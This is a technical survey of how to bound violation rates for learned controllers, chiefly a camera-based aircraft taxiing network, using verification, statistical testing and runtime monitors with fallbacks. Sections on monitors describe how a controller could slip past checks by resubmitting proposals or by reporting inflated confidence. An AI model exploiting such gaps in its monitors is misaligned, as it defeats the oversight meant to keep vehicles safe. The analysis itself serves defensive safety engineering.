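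The calculation assumes that the images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the model draws a new perception error at every step. A shadow that stays in view from one image to the next breaks this assumption. If the same shadows cause both wrong turns, the chance of a heading violation could be as high as 3.7%, almost four times the calculated figure, even with the same table of errors. The researchers also modelled a check that rejects suspicious images and takes new ones. It rejects 18% of images and cuts both violation probabilities by more than half. However, the model draws each new image independently, and in practice the next image will often contain the same shadow.

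The table is also only an estimate. In 398 images from far to the left of the centreline, TaxiNet never placed the aircraft on the right, so the table gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule, 398 clean images support a limit of only about 0.75%. The team therefore computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities too, but within a two-hour limit the software could handle only three steps of taxiing. To get that far, the team had to leave out the mistakes that never occurred in the data. (In a shorter case that they could compute both ways, leaving them out made very little difference.)

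Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, represent uncertainty in the model by replacing each probability with an interval. The model checker then uses the worst value in each interval. They also widen the intervals to allow for differences within a range. For example, a detector that usually finds an obstacle at 20 metres may often miss it at 25, which a single probability for the whole range would not show.

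They checked the predictions against complete simulated runs of a car with automatic emergency braking. The car approached a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away and crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so the true probability of a safe stop was about 34%. Models with single probabilities never produced a range that contained the true value, however finely the team divided the distances. The widened intervals always contained it, but in a related test they became very broad when the distance ranges were wide. The method also assumes that a standard fitted curve captures how quickly detection changes with distance, and the true change could be steeper.

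### Sampling the system as a black box

Engineers who have no usable model of the vehicle can start it in many states and record what happens. This usually gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. "Approximately" means that the guarantee allows a small fraction of exceptions, and "probably" means that an unlucky sample can make it false.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, draw N states at random from the safe set, which for the aircraft would be combinations of position, heading and speed on the runway. They let the system run for one step from each. An optimiser then searches for a barrier function, a formula whose value is zero or more at every safe state and negative at every unsafe one. In each sampled step, the value must not drop below a fixed fraction of what it was before. A value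 that obeys this rule can't go from positive to negative, so the system can't leave the safe set. If the search succeeds, then with confidence 1 − δ:

for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states, the next step is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂

The guarantee has two layers because two things vary: α₁ allows for bad states and α₂ for bad luck in a good state, such as a gust. The required sample is

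N ≥ (2 / α₁α₂) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the barrier function. If both fractions are 1%, δ is 0.1% and the function has ten coefficients, this comes to about 358,000 one-step trials.

Another version samples the layers separately, by repeating the step M times from each state with different disturbances. This requires a simulator, or some other way to return to exactly the same state. With one choice of settings, this version gives the same guarantee from about 14,000 states, but it repeats the step about 6,900 times from each, for a total of almost 100 million steps. Wu and colleagues see this version as advantageous when engineers can sample only a limited number of states.

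The barrier function contributes less to the one-step claim than it seems to. A function that equals zero throughout the safe set meets every condition if all the sampled steps ended in that set, and no function meets them if any step ended outside it. The search therefore succeeds exactly when the sample contains no violations, and the ordinary rule for violation-free tests gives the same guarantee from about 69,000 steps.

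Even a good one-step guarantee becomes weak over a whole run. If each step is safe with 99% probability, the chance of 900 safe steps in a row is about one in 8,500. The states where the guarantee fails make this worse, because Wu and colleagues sample the safe set evenly but a vehicle visits some states more often than others. If the bad 1% of states are those around the crossing where TaxiNet lost the centreline, every full-length run down the runway goes through them. Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the guarantee at every step, but accept that it doesn't cover every possible trajectory.

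Engineers could instead sample states from real runs and set a much stricter limit per step. But for a target of one excursion in a million runs, this takes 3 million clean runs, the same number as the classical rule.

### Bounding the next error with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to bound the next one. Suppose engineers record the largest gap between the network's position estimate and the true position in each of 99 taxi runs, and the 95th smallest gap is 0.8 metres. In the next run, the largest gap will be at most 0.8 metres with a probability of at least 95%. Collecting the past errors is called calibration, and the 95% is called the coverage. If the controller keeps the estimated position within 1.2 metres of the centreline, the true position stays within 2 metres of it in at least 95% of runs.

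This works if the hundred runs are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to happen in any order. The new gap is then equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the ranking, and 95 of those places are at or below the limit. The engineers don't need to know anything about the network or the shape of its error distribution. Independent runs in unchanging conditions are exchangeable, but successive images within a run usually aren't, so the example uses one number per run.

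The coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 99 runs, about one set in forty gives a limit whose true coverage is below 90%. The method also needs at least 999,999 calibration runs to give a finite limit that the aircraft exceeds at most once in a million runs.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses conformal prediction for a vehicle driving among others. A learned predictor estimates where the others will go, and calibration on recorded trajectories turns each estimate into a region that should contain the true position. A planner then chooses a route that avoids these regions. The guarantee applies to traffic like that in the recordings and may fail when traffic density, visibility or local driving habits change, so the paper develops a version of the method that allows for such changes.

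Engineers can also cause a change by updating the controller. In the taxiing example, they measured the errors under one controller and then used the result to make it steer more cautiously. The aircraft now follows different paths, so its camera takes different pictures, and the next run is no longer exchangeable with the 99 before it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates the largest shift that an update could cause and makes the guarantee hold under a shift of that size.

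Such a correction is practical for modest guarantees. If an update changes the probability of any event by at most 0.02, coverage of 95% falls to 93% at worst. For a target of one violation in a million runs, the change in probability would have to be below one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that for camera images.

Engineers can also give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. The weights depend on how much more or less likely each observation is under those conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these changes in likelihood are hard to evaluate for high-dimensional data, which has limited practical use. Its own method starts from a controller that is assumed to be safe, so an assurance case would need other evidence of that controller's safety.

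### How far a certified 0.5 is from a safety target

Randomized smoothing adds random noise with a known distribution to a system, so engineers can calculate how much the probability of an outcome could change if the centre of that distribution shifted. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, applied this method to three learned controllers that steer a simulated robot towards a goal, adding the noise to the controllers' proposed actions. They ran each controller once from each of 256 random seeds, which fix the starting conditions, and repeated the runs with another noise setting. A run succeeded if the robot incurred no safety cost before it reached the goal or completed 500 steps.

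If p is a lower bound on the probability of success without a shift, the bound with a shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the largest total shift relative to the noise, here about 0.1. These are the results for one of the noise settings:

| Controller | Successes in 256 runs | Observed violation rate | Certified limit on the violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
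| 1 | 211 | 18% | 34% |
| 2 | 187 | 27% | 44% |
| 3 | 205 | 20% | 37% |

The other setting gave nearly the same figures, and all six limits hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence. Statistical uncertainty accounts for 13 percentage points of the difference between the last two columns, and the allowance for shifts accounts for about 4 more.

Khilji and colleagues describe the result as a success probability above 0.5 for every controller. That threshold excludes only controllers that fail in at least half their runs. A target of one violation in a million runs is between 340,000 and 440,000 times stricter than the limits in the table. More runs would bring the limits closer to the observed rates, but those rates are around 20%.

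The definition of success also helped, because it included many runs in which the robot ran out of time without reaching its goal. An earlier study that required the robot to reach the goal before incurring any cost did not certify even 0.5. The limits apply only to an equal mix of the 256 starting conditions, but they show that a finite test can support a guarantee against every shift below a given size, including untested ones.

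### Proving that no violation can happen

Reachability analysis follows all possible runs at once. Engineers start with a region that contains every permitted starting state, compute a region certain to contain every state the vehicle could be in one step later, and repeat this for each further step. If none of the regions touches an unsafe state, no run can violate the requirement, so the violation probability within the model is zero. If the regions stop growing, the proof holds for unlimited time.

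The computed regions are usually larger than the true ones, because exact calculation is impossible for many systems. A proof can therefore fail even when the controller is safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to decide what to change. When a region includes an unsafe state, the method works backwards to a step at which a different action would still have helped, since a car already too close to an obstacle can't avoid it by braking. It then changes the controller's action in the affected parts of the state space and tries the proof again.

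One of Kresse and colleagues' test systems, a simulated car, had completed 1,000 sampled runs without a violation, which supports an upper limit of about 0.3% on the violation rate. The reachability analysis still found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed the controller's action in 39 small cells, several of which the sampled runs had almost never entered. They can't tell whether the violation was real but rare or came from the oversized regions, but in either case the repaired controller has a proof that the original lacked.

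This kind of repair also keeps more test evidence valid than retraining does, because any earlier run that never entered a changed cell would have gone the same way after the repair.

The proof requires a model whose regions include everything the real vehicle could do. It also requires a controller that divides the state space into finitely many cells and assigns one action to each. In one example, where one car follows another, the proof covers unlimited time for all five repaired controllers. The model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so the proof doesn't cover what happens when that car brakes.

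These controllers receive the vehicle's state as numbers, not as camera images. A comparable proof for TaxiNet would need a model of every image the camera could capture of the runway in all permitted light and weather. Even for controllers that don't use images, Kresse and colleagues consider systems with more state variables the main challenge for future work.

### Detecting an error in the model or the sample

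A reachability model is the easiest to refute. It is meant to include every possible movement, so one recorded step that ends outside the predicted region proves it wrong. Engineers can check this at every step of every test run if they can measure the true state accurately.

A probabilistic model allows for occasional unlikely outcomes, so checking it takes more data. Cleaveland and colleagues could compare predictions with complete runs because their car crashed often. If a model predicts one excursion in a million runs, the same comparison takes millions of runs. The model's components are easier to check. In the TaxiNet table, the network reads "straight" as "pointing right" in 2.1% of images, or about 6 out of 300. If 30 out of 300 new images taken at dusk show that error, the table doesn't apply at dusk.

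Engineers should check sequences as well as single images, because a table can have the right probabilities for single images and still be wrong about how often two errors occur in a row. If recorded runs contain far more of these pairs than the model predicts, a lasting cause such as a shadow is probably responsible.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) make the comparison of error rates part of the guarantee. They build a model with probability intervals from data collected in one environment and use it to compute a limit on the violation probability. They then collect runs in a new environment and use Bayesian statistics to calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. If that probability is 97%, the old limit holds in the new environment with 97% confidence.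 In their experiments, this method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

States with little new data receive a low probability even when nothing has changed, so Peper and colleagues prefer to summarise the results with the median over all states. This could be misleading for the taxiing aircraft, because the states near the edge of the pavement are the rarest and most dangerous, and the median can be high even if the network fails in all of them. The formal guarantee applies to a stricter version that uses the worst state instead of the median.

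With conformal prediction, engineers can count how often new errors exceed the limit. At 95% coverage, they should expect this in about 5 of 100 runs, and 15 would be strong evidence that conditions have changed. For a guarantee based on random sampling, they must instead compare the sampled states and conditions with those the vehicle meets in service. This can show that the sample includes too few early mornings, for example, but only if they recorded the time of day.

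All these checks need data from the new conditions, and nearly all need the true position too. An operator can collect both before relying on the controller, for instance by having a pilot taxi the aircraft at a new airport while the network runs without steering. But the pilot will mostly stay close to the centreline, so these runs will include few images from positions where a learned controller is about to leave the pavement.

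## What do a runtime monitor and a fallback controller add to the bound?

The bounds so far describe a learned controller that steers the aircraft alone, and most of them need new evidence whenever the controller changes. In runtime assurance, engineers instead accept that the network will sometimes steer towards the grass, and they add a monitor that detects this in time and a fallback controller that takes over. If the monitor and fallback controller are simple and stay the same, the evidence about them may remain valid through many versions of the network.

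### The Simplex architecture

Most designs follow the Simplex architecture. A learned controller, which need not be trusted, proposes steering commands, and a monitor checks the commands, the aircraft's position or both. A switching rule determines when to hand control to a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the fallback has to keep the vehicle stable and safe, possibly at the expense of performance. For the taxiing aircraft, it could brake to a stop. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and quote Sha's 2001 summary of the idea, "using simplicity to control complexity".

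US Air Force F-16s carry a system of this kind in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. It lets the pilot fly until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) uses it as an example.

Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the fallback in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly before use. Another school assumes nothing about the fallback. Its monitor predicts the trajectory the fallback would follow from the present state, checks that it is safe, and keeps the latest one that passed in reserve. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance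 of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can replace the advance proof. In its case study, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to a group of simulated F-16s, but the checks prevented every collision. The paper's proof depends on the model that predicts the trajectories, so an error in that model affects every check.

### How early the monitor has to act

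*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit now, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the vehicle within those limits from then on. An aircraft one metre from the edge of the pavement and heading for the grass at full speed is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable. Because it checks only at intervals, it has to switch early enough to allow for how far the state can change between checks.

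For example, suppose that the edge of the pavement is 15 metres from the centreline and the aircraft is pointing 10 degrees off course. It takes 0.8 seconds for the monitor to react and the brakes to engage, after which the aircraft slows by 2 metres per second every second without changing direction. (These figures are invented.)

| | At 13 m/s (25 knots) | At 6.5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways movement before the brakes engage | 1.8 m | 0.9 m |
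| Sideways movement while braking | 7.3 m | 1.8 m |
| Furthest point from the centreline at which to act | 5.9 m | 12.3 m |

At full taxiing speed, the monitor has to intervene before the aircraft is halfway to the edge. If the position estimate can be wrong by 2 metres, the limit for intervening drops to 3.9 metres. Intervening earlier causes more unnecessary stops, and an aircraft stopped on a runway is itself a problem.

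Halving the speed more than doubles the distance at which the monitor can still wait before intervening. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system that uses this by commanding the taxiing aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The preferred monitor calculates the cross-track error from GPS velocity. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, the system uses a conventional image-processing program that detects the centreline, and if neither works, it relies on inertial sensors.

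To test the system, Cofer's team at the aerospace company Collins deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. The test shows the mechanism working on errors of a known kind, but Cofer gives no violation rate.

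### A monitored neural network in flight

Boeing and Collins flew a similar design, in which a neural network plans a route around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which has two layers of 256 artificial neurons and learned by trial and error in a simple simulator. Its eight inputs include the speeds and headings of both aircraft and the distance between them. It produces a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, in less than 60 milliseconds, and the ordinary autopilot flies the route. The simulated aircraft was made less able to turn than the real one, so that the real one could follow any route the network planned.

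In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its original route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the remaining 2% is too much for the network to work without a safety layer. In 2021, Boeing demonstrated the system on a Cessna 208, a single-engine turboprop, near Moses Lake in Washington State.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how the safety layer works. A conventional backup planner proposes its own route alongside the network's. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path, checks whether each route keeps the two aircraft far enough apart, and selects the one that the autopilot will fly. This monitor can reject a bad plan before the aircraft begins to follow it, unlike one that waits for the aircraft to drift. The cases Cofer lists for the monitor include ordinary encounters,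 a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network.

The network had at least one defect that nobody had planted. Cofer and two colleagues analyzed it with a program that proves or refutes statements about neural networks. They confirmed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance.

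Neither Cofer's account nor that of Osipychev and colleagues gives a failure rate for the monitored system in flight, and a demonstration of this kind could hardly provide a useful one. Even 100 encounters without a failure would only support an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, which is higher than the unmonitored network's failure rate in simulation.

A monitor could not have prevented most of the simulated failures, because the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was inevitable. If that was true of three-quarters of the failures, for example, a perfect monitor and a perfect backup planner would still leave 1.5% of encounters unresolved. Those encounters need an earlier alert. The network also learned in a simulator where the other aircraft never changed course. If the monitor also predicts that the other aircraft will hold its course, an unexpected turn could cause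 both to fail.

Other flight tests use a human as the fallback. The X-62A is a modified fighter in which machine-learning programs have flown mock dogfights with safety pilots on board who could disengage them. The pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned test in which a neural network flies as a wingman in daylight, with an automatic collision-avoidance system and a safety pilot. If anything unforeseen happens, the human pilots of both aircraft take control and end the test. A human fallback is sensible for an experiment, but the pilot's chance of failing to act in time would be hard to quantify.

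### What ASTM F3269 asks for

F3269 covers unmanned aircraft with "complex functions", its term for software or hardware, including machine learning, that hasn't gone through accepted aviation design assurance. It requires an input manager, a monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function, its term for the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these components must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a network's steering error could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback need the most demanding level.

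The designer has to define an inner limit that triggers the fallback and an outer limit beyond which the whole system has failed. In the example above, these would be 5.9 and 15 metres from the centreline. The designer must also quantify every delay between the sensor's reading and the end of the recovery, which is how the 0.8 seconds would enter the calculation. The monitor and fallback may use only data that the input manager has checked for valid ranges and for consistency with independent measurements. A monitor that used TaxiNet's position estimate without these checks would not comply.

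ASTM also requires the designer to work out the system's coverage, which consists of the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can deal with it. If D_M is the set of conditions that the monitors cover and D_RF the set that the fallbacks cover, the coverage is

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

The aircraft may operate only in conditions that the monitors and the fallback both cover. If the monitors work day and night but the brakes are adequate only on dry tarmac, coverage is limited to dry tarmac, day or night. Coverage also excludes encounters that begin too close for any manoeuvre to help, like most of the Boeing network's failures, so the operator would have to prevent them in some other way.

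The standard recommends that designers keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and not use runtime assurance to excuse a poorly designed complex function. It sets no maximum violation rate of its own, and the safety assessment for each aircraft determines how much rigour is required.

One stated aim is to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. In 2020, Cofer described a more ambitious goal, in which the US regulator would accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient, so that developers could change the learned part without recertifying the vehicle.

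### A bound that holds for any learned controller

The original Simplex guarantee assumes that the monitor knows the vehicle's exact state and has only one proposed action to check at each step. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that needs neither assumption.

At each step, the monitor issues a set of permitted actions. If the learned controller chooses one of them, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. An action counts as safe if it keeps the vehicle within its safety requirement and in a state from which the fallback can still recover. An unsafe action doesn't always lead to a violation, but nothing guarantees that it won't.

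Let α_t be an upper limit on the probability that the set issued at step t contains at least one unsafe action. Let η be an upper limit on the probability that the design argument fails. This argument claims that a run with only safe actions, and with handovers to the fallback only while the monitor's sets have been correct, never violates the requirement. Over T steps,

P(any violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

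A violation can happen only if some permitted set contained an unsafe action or the design argument failed, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these events. The learned controller doesn't appear in the sum, so the bound holds for any controller, even one that changes in the middle of a run or searches for the monitor's mistakes.

With 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁶ each and an η of 10⁻⁴, the limit is 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴, or 1.1 violations in 1,000 runs. That is about a thousand times the target of one excursion in a million taxi runs. Meeting the target for a five-minute run would require about 10⁻⁹ per step and an η of about 10⁻⁷.

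The learned controller must have no way to reach the steering except through the monitor, and it must not be able to weaken the monitor's check. If the monitor skipped its check whenever the controller reported high confidence, a bad controller could avoid the check by always reporting high confidence.

Each α_t also has to hold whatever happened earlier in the run. A one-in-a-million error rate, averaged over all images, doesn't qualify if the rate rises to one in ten after a few seconds of glare. Wan and colleagues offer a way around this. The monitor keeps a region that should contain the vehicle's true state, and permits only actions that are safe everywhere in that region. If Γ is the probability that the true state is outside the region at any time during the run, and the calculation of the permitted actions adds no random error, the limit becomes

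P(any violation) ≤ Γ + η

A shadow that spoils thirty position estimates in a row now counts once instead of thirty times. The region has to contain all parts of the state at once, which is stricter than containing each part separately. If a state consists of 13 numbers and each has an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals are correct together only 51% of the time.

### Why checking proposals one at a time is not enough

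Instead of computing a set of safe actions, many monitors test each proposed action, perhaps by simulating its consequences or scoring it with another trained network. Suppose such a test accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If it rejects a proposal, the controller may submit another, and planners that use language models or random sampling often generate many candidates anyway.

If every candidate is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k candidates passes the test is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50. The vehicle then carries out the unsafe action. This can happen even if the controller isn't hostile, as long as it keeps proposing candidates until one passes.

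The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the test is always wrong about either all the candidates or none, the probability stays at 5%. If it is never wrong about more than one at a time, the probability rises to 50% for 10 candidates and 100% for 20. The Boeing planner can also produce a new route after a rejection, but the monitor's errors about successive routes would probably be related, because it compares them all with the same predicted path of the other aircraft.

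Limiting the number of tries and using a stricter test can keep the total error rate down. With at most 10 candidates and an error rate of 0.5% for each, the total can't exceed 5%. A correct set of permitted actions needs no such limit, because it is equally safe however often the controller tries. Wan and colleagues prove that, for a single step, this condition is also necessary. The worst possible controller would choose an unsafe action whenever the set contained one, so no smaller limit on unsafe actions can hold for every controller.

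### When different states look alike

A monitor can issue a useful set only if its sensors reveal enough about the state. Suppose that in fog the runway looks much the same from 5 metres left of the centreline as from 5 metres right of it. On the left, the aircraft needs to steer right. On the right, the same command is unsafe. Wan and colleagues prove that any monitor must satisfy

α + β + δ ≥ 1

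Here α is the limit on the monitor's chance of permitting an unsafe action when the aircraft is on the right, and β is the limit on its chance of withholding the correct command when the aircraft is on the left. The total variation distance, δ, measures how much the sensor readings differ between the two positions. It is 0 if the readings follow the same distribution in both positions and 1 if they always reveal the aircraft's position.

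If δ is 0, the monitor must permit the right turn equally often in both positions. If it permits the turn at most once in a million times when the turn is unsafe, it also permits it at most once in a million times when the turn is needed. With the same limit on unsafe turns and a δ of 0.3, it can permit the turn up to about 30% of the time when needed. For it to permit the turn 99% of the time when needed, δ must be nearly 0.99.

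Waiting for more images helps only if they contain some information about the difference between the positions. Wan and colleagues show that, in a simple model with independent noise, the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred images raise it at most tenfold. If the positions look identical, the limit stays at zero.

An aircraft that can't distinguish between two positions can still be safe. Engineers may be able to prove at the design stage that it can never be 5 metres to the right, in which case the ambiguity doesn't matter. The monitor can permit only commands that are safe in both positions, such as a very slow movement straight ahead, or it can hand over to the fallback. Engineers can also add a sensor that distinguishes the two positions, as GPS would in most fog. Without one of these measures, the monitor can permit fewer unsafe commands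 only by refusing more of the commands that the aircraft needs.

### What the safety case then depends on

Under Wan and colleagues' theorem, a new version of the taxiing network does not need 3 million clean runs of its own, as long as the state estimate, the calculation of permitted actions and the fallback stay the same. A poor version would cause more stops but would not change the limit on violations.

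However, engineers can replace TaxiNet freely only if the monitor gets the aircraft's position from another source, such as the GPS and inertial sensors in Cofer's design. If the monitor used TaxiNet's estimates to decide what is safe, each new version would change Γ and need its own evidence.

An independent position estimate needs strong evidence too. If η is 10⁻⁷ and the target is one violation in a million, Γ can be at most 9 × 10⁻⁷. Supporting that by testing alone would take about 3.3 million clean runs. The estimate also has to be reliable wherever any future controller might take the aircraft. Wan and colleagues warn that an error limit calibrated on one controller's runs may not hold for others. This is probably a smaller problem for GPS, whose errors depend little on steering, than for a camera that might be pointed at the runway from an unfamiliar angle.

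An error in the vehicle model can invalidate every check. The table above uses a deceleration of 2 metres per second every second. On a wet runway where the brakes achieve only half of that, an aircraft at full taxiing speed moves 1.8 metres sideways before the brakes engage and another 14.7 metres while stopping. It would leave the pavement even if the monitor acted at the centreline. A monitor that still used the dry-runway figures would not trigger braking until the aircraft was 5.9 metres from the centreline, even with a perfect position estimate.

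Making the learned controller replaceable also makes the requirement for the fallback much stricter. In the invented assurance case for the taxiing aircraft, the brake was allowed to fail in one drift out of a thousand because only one run in a thousand contained a drift. A new version of the controller might drift in every run, and the brake could then fail in only one drift out of a million. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 staged drifts without a failure can support the original claim about the brake, but the stricter claim requires 3 million, or a convincing proof of the brake's design. Some vehicles have no fallback as simple as stopping.

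As a compromise, the engineers could keep the thousandfold allowance and test the drift rate of each new version, which would take only about 3,000 runs without a drift. They would also have to show that the new version's drifts are no harder to stop than the old ones, because a brake that stops slow drifts may act too late in a sharp turn.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback controller both execute correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating system fault can stop them. If they run on the same computer as the learned controller, one crash could therefore disable all three.

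In 2020, Cofer raised a more basic doubt about whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned part. They probably can when the task is keeping to a surveyed runway, because the position of the centreline is known and GPS receivers and brakes are familiar technology. If only the camera can detect an obstacle, the monitor would also have to recognise objects in images, and verifying it would be much the same problem as verifying the original network.

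## Can a system estimate its own chance of a violation while it runs?

Most of the monitors described so far compare a position or a command with a fixed limit and give a yes-or-no answer. An assurance measure instead gives a probability, which can warn of problems that the position estimate alone would miss. This works only if the probability is roughly right, and some probabilities are much easier to check than others.

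### A probability for the aircraft's true position

For the taxiing aircraft, Asaadi and colleagues compute the measure with a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities, not a neural network. Arrows run from each quantity to those it directly informs, and each arrow has a set of probabilities. The diagram repeats at every time step, and some arrows lead from one step to the next.

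The central quantity is the true cross-track error, which the model divides into nine ranges. Seven cover the 4 metres between the two limits, and the other two run from the limits to the edges of the runway. The program observes the camera image, the neural network's estimates of cross-track and heading error, and the output of a detector for unusual images, but it can't observe which range the aircraft is in.

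The aircraft's previous movement is one source of information. Its position depends on where it was a third of a second ago and how the controller steered, and the controller steers by the neural network's estimates. If the aircraft was probably 1.5 metres left of the centreline but the network placed it 1 metre to the right, the controller will have steered further left, so the model shifts probability towards the left-hand limit.

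The other source is the current image. A set of 280 decision trees, each a series of simple tests on pixel values, uses the image to calculate a probability for each of the nine ranges. The trees don't use the neural network's estimate, so they can contradict it. If the detector marks the image as unusual, the model gives the image less weight.

The team learned these probabilities from about 37,000 flight-simulator images with known true positions. For the movement part, they started with equal probabilities for all nine ranges and adjusted them to the data, so the probabilities stay equal in situations unlike any in the data.

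The program calculates the assurance measure by adding the probabilities of the seven ranges inside the limit, which came to about 95% in the scenario mentioned earlier. It can also forecast the next two seconds by running the model six steps of 0.33 seconds ahead without new images. The forecast normally becomes less certain with each step. The program rejects the tracking claim once the combined probability of the two outer ranges reaches the 30% threshold.

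Asaadi and colleagues compared this rule with checking whether the neural network's own estimate exceeds 2 metres. They define specificity as the share of violations that a method detects, and sensitivity as the share of acceptable positions that it accepts.

| Neural network's training images | Test conditions | Specificity, estimate alone | Specificity, model | Sensitivity, estimate alone | Sensitivity, model |
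| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afternoon | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.87 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 am | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 |

The biggest improvement came under the overcast sky, but there the model also wrongly rejected a fifth of the acceptable positions. With a new reading every third of a second, an aircraft that stopped at every rejection would make little progress. In clear weather at 11:45, the model still missed a fifth of the violations. Its perfect scores are also uncertain, since even detecting 300 violations out of 300 would be consistent with a miss rate of 1%.

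### What a 30% trigger decides

The 30% threshold is a rule for when to stop, not a limit on the excursion rate. It reflects a trade-off between continuing during a violation and stopping needlessly. Suppose the first carries a penalty of 7 and the second a penalty of 3. If the probability of a violation is p, the expected penalty is 7p for continuing and 3(1 − p) for stopping. These are equal at p = 0.3, so stopping is better above 30%. Asaadi and colleagues relied on engineering judgement instead of a formula like this, but the trade-off is the same.

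The excursion rate depends on quantities the threshold doesn't include. Suppose the aircraft drifts past 2 metres in one run out of a thousand, always stops in time if the model detects the drift, and ends up on the grass in half of the undetected drifts. With the same 30% threshold, there are 5 excursions in a million runs if the model misses 1% of drifts and 100 if it misses 20%.

The miss rates in the table can't be used directly in this calculation, because they apply to single moments. A drift that lasts several seconds gives the model several chances to detect it, though one shadow could make the model miss every time. To support the target, engineers would have to measure what fraction of whole drifts the system stopped in time.

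*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) shows a later version of the display on a runway crossing without a centreline and on stretches with shadows. The display combines the forecast, the probability of a violation, a warning about unusual images and the action the system takes. These are sensible tests because Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet failed in shadows and at crossings, but engineers knew about both problems in advance.

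### Detecting unfamiliar images

A detector for unusual images has to work without being told in advance what the unusual thing will be. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, aim for one with a known false-alarm rate. Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the steps. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, then tries to rebuild the image from them. It usually rebuilds images well if they resemble its training images and badly if they don't, so the size of the error indicates how unusual an image is.

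The detector compares this error with the errors on a calibration set of familiar images. The image's p-value is the share of calibration errors that are at least as large. About 1% of familiar images have a p-value of 0.01 or less, so a single low value is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar. The detector therefore accumulates evidence with bets like those the sceptic used to test the excursion rate. If the fortune starts at one dollar, a first p-value of 0.01 raises it to about $4.50, and one of 0.5 lowers it to 64 cents. The detector raises an alarm if the fortune stays high.

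The bets are fair only if the p-values are independent. Successive camera images are too similar for that, so the sceptic's winnings would grow even on a familiar runway. One remedy is to rebuild each image several times with random variations and bet on the results. But because all the versions come from the same original, a harmless image that is slightly odd can make every version look abnormal.

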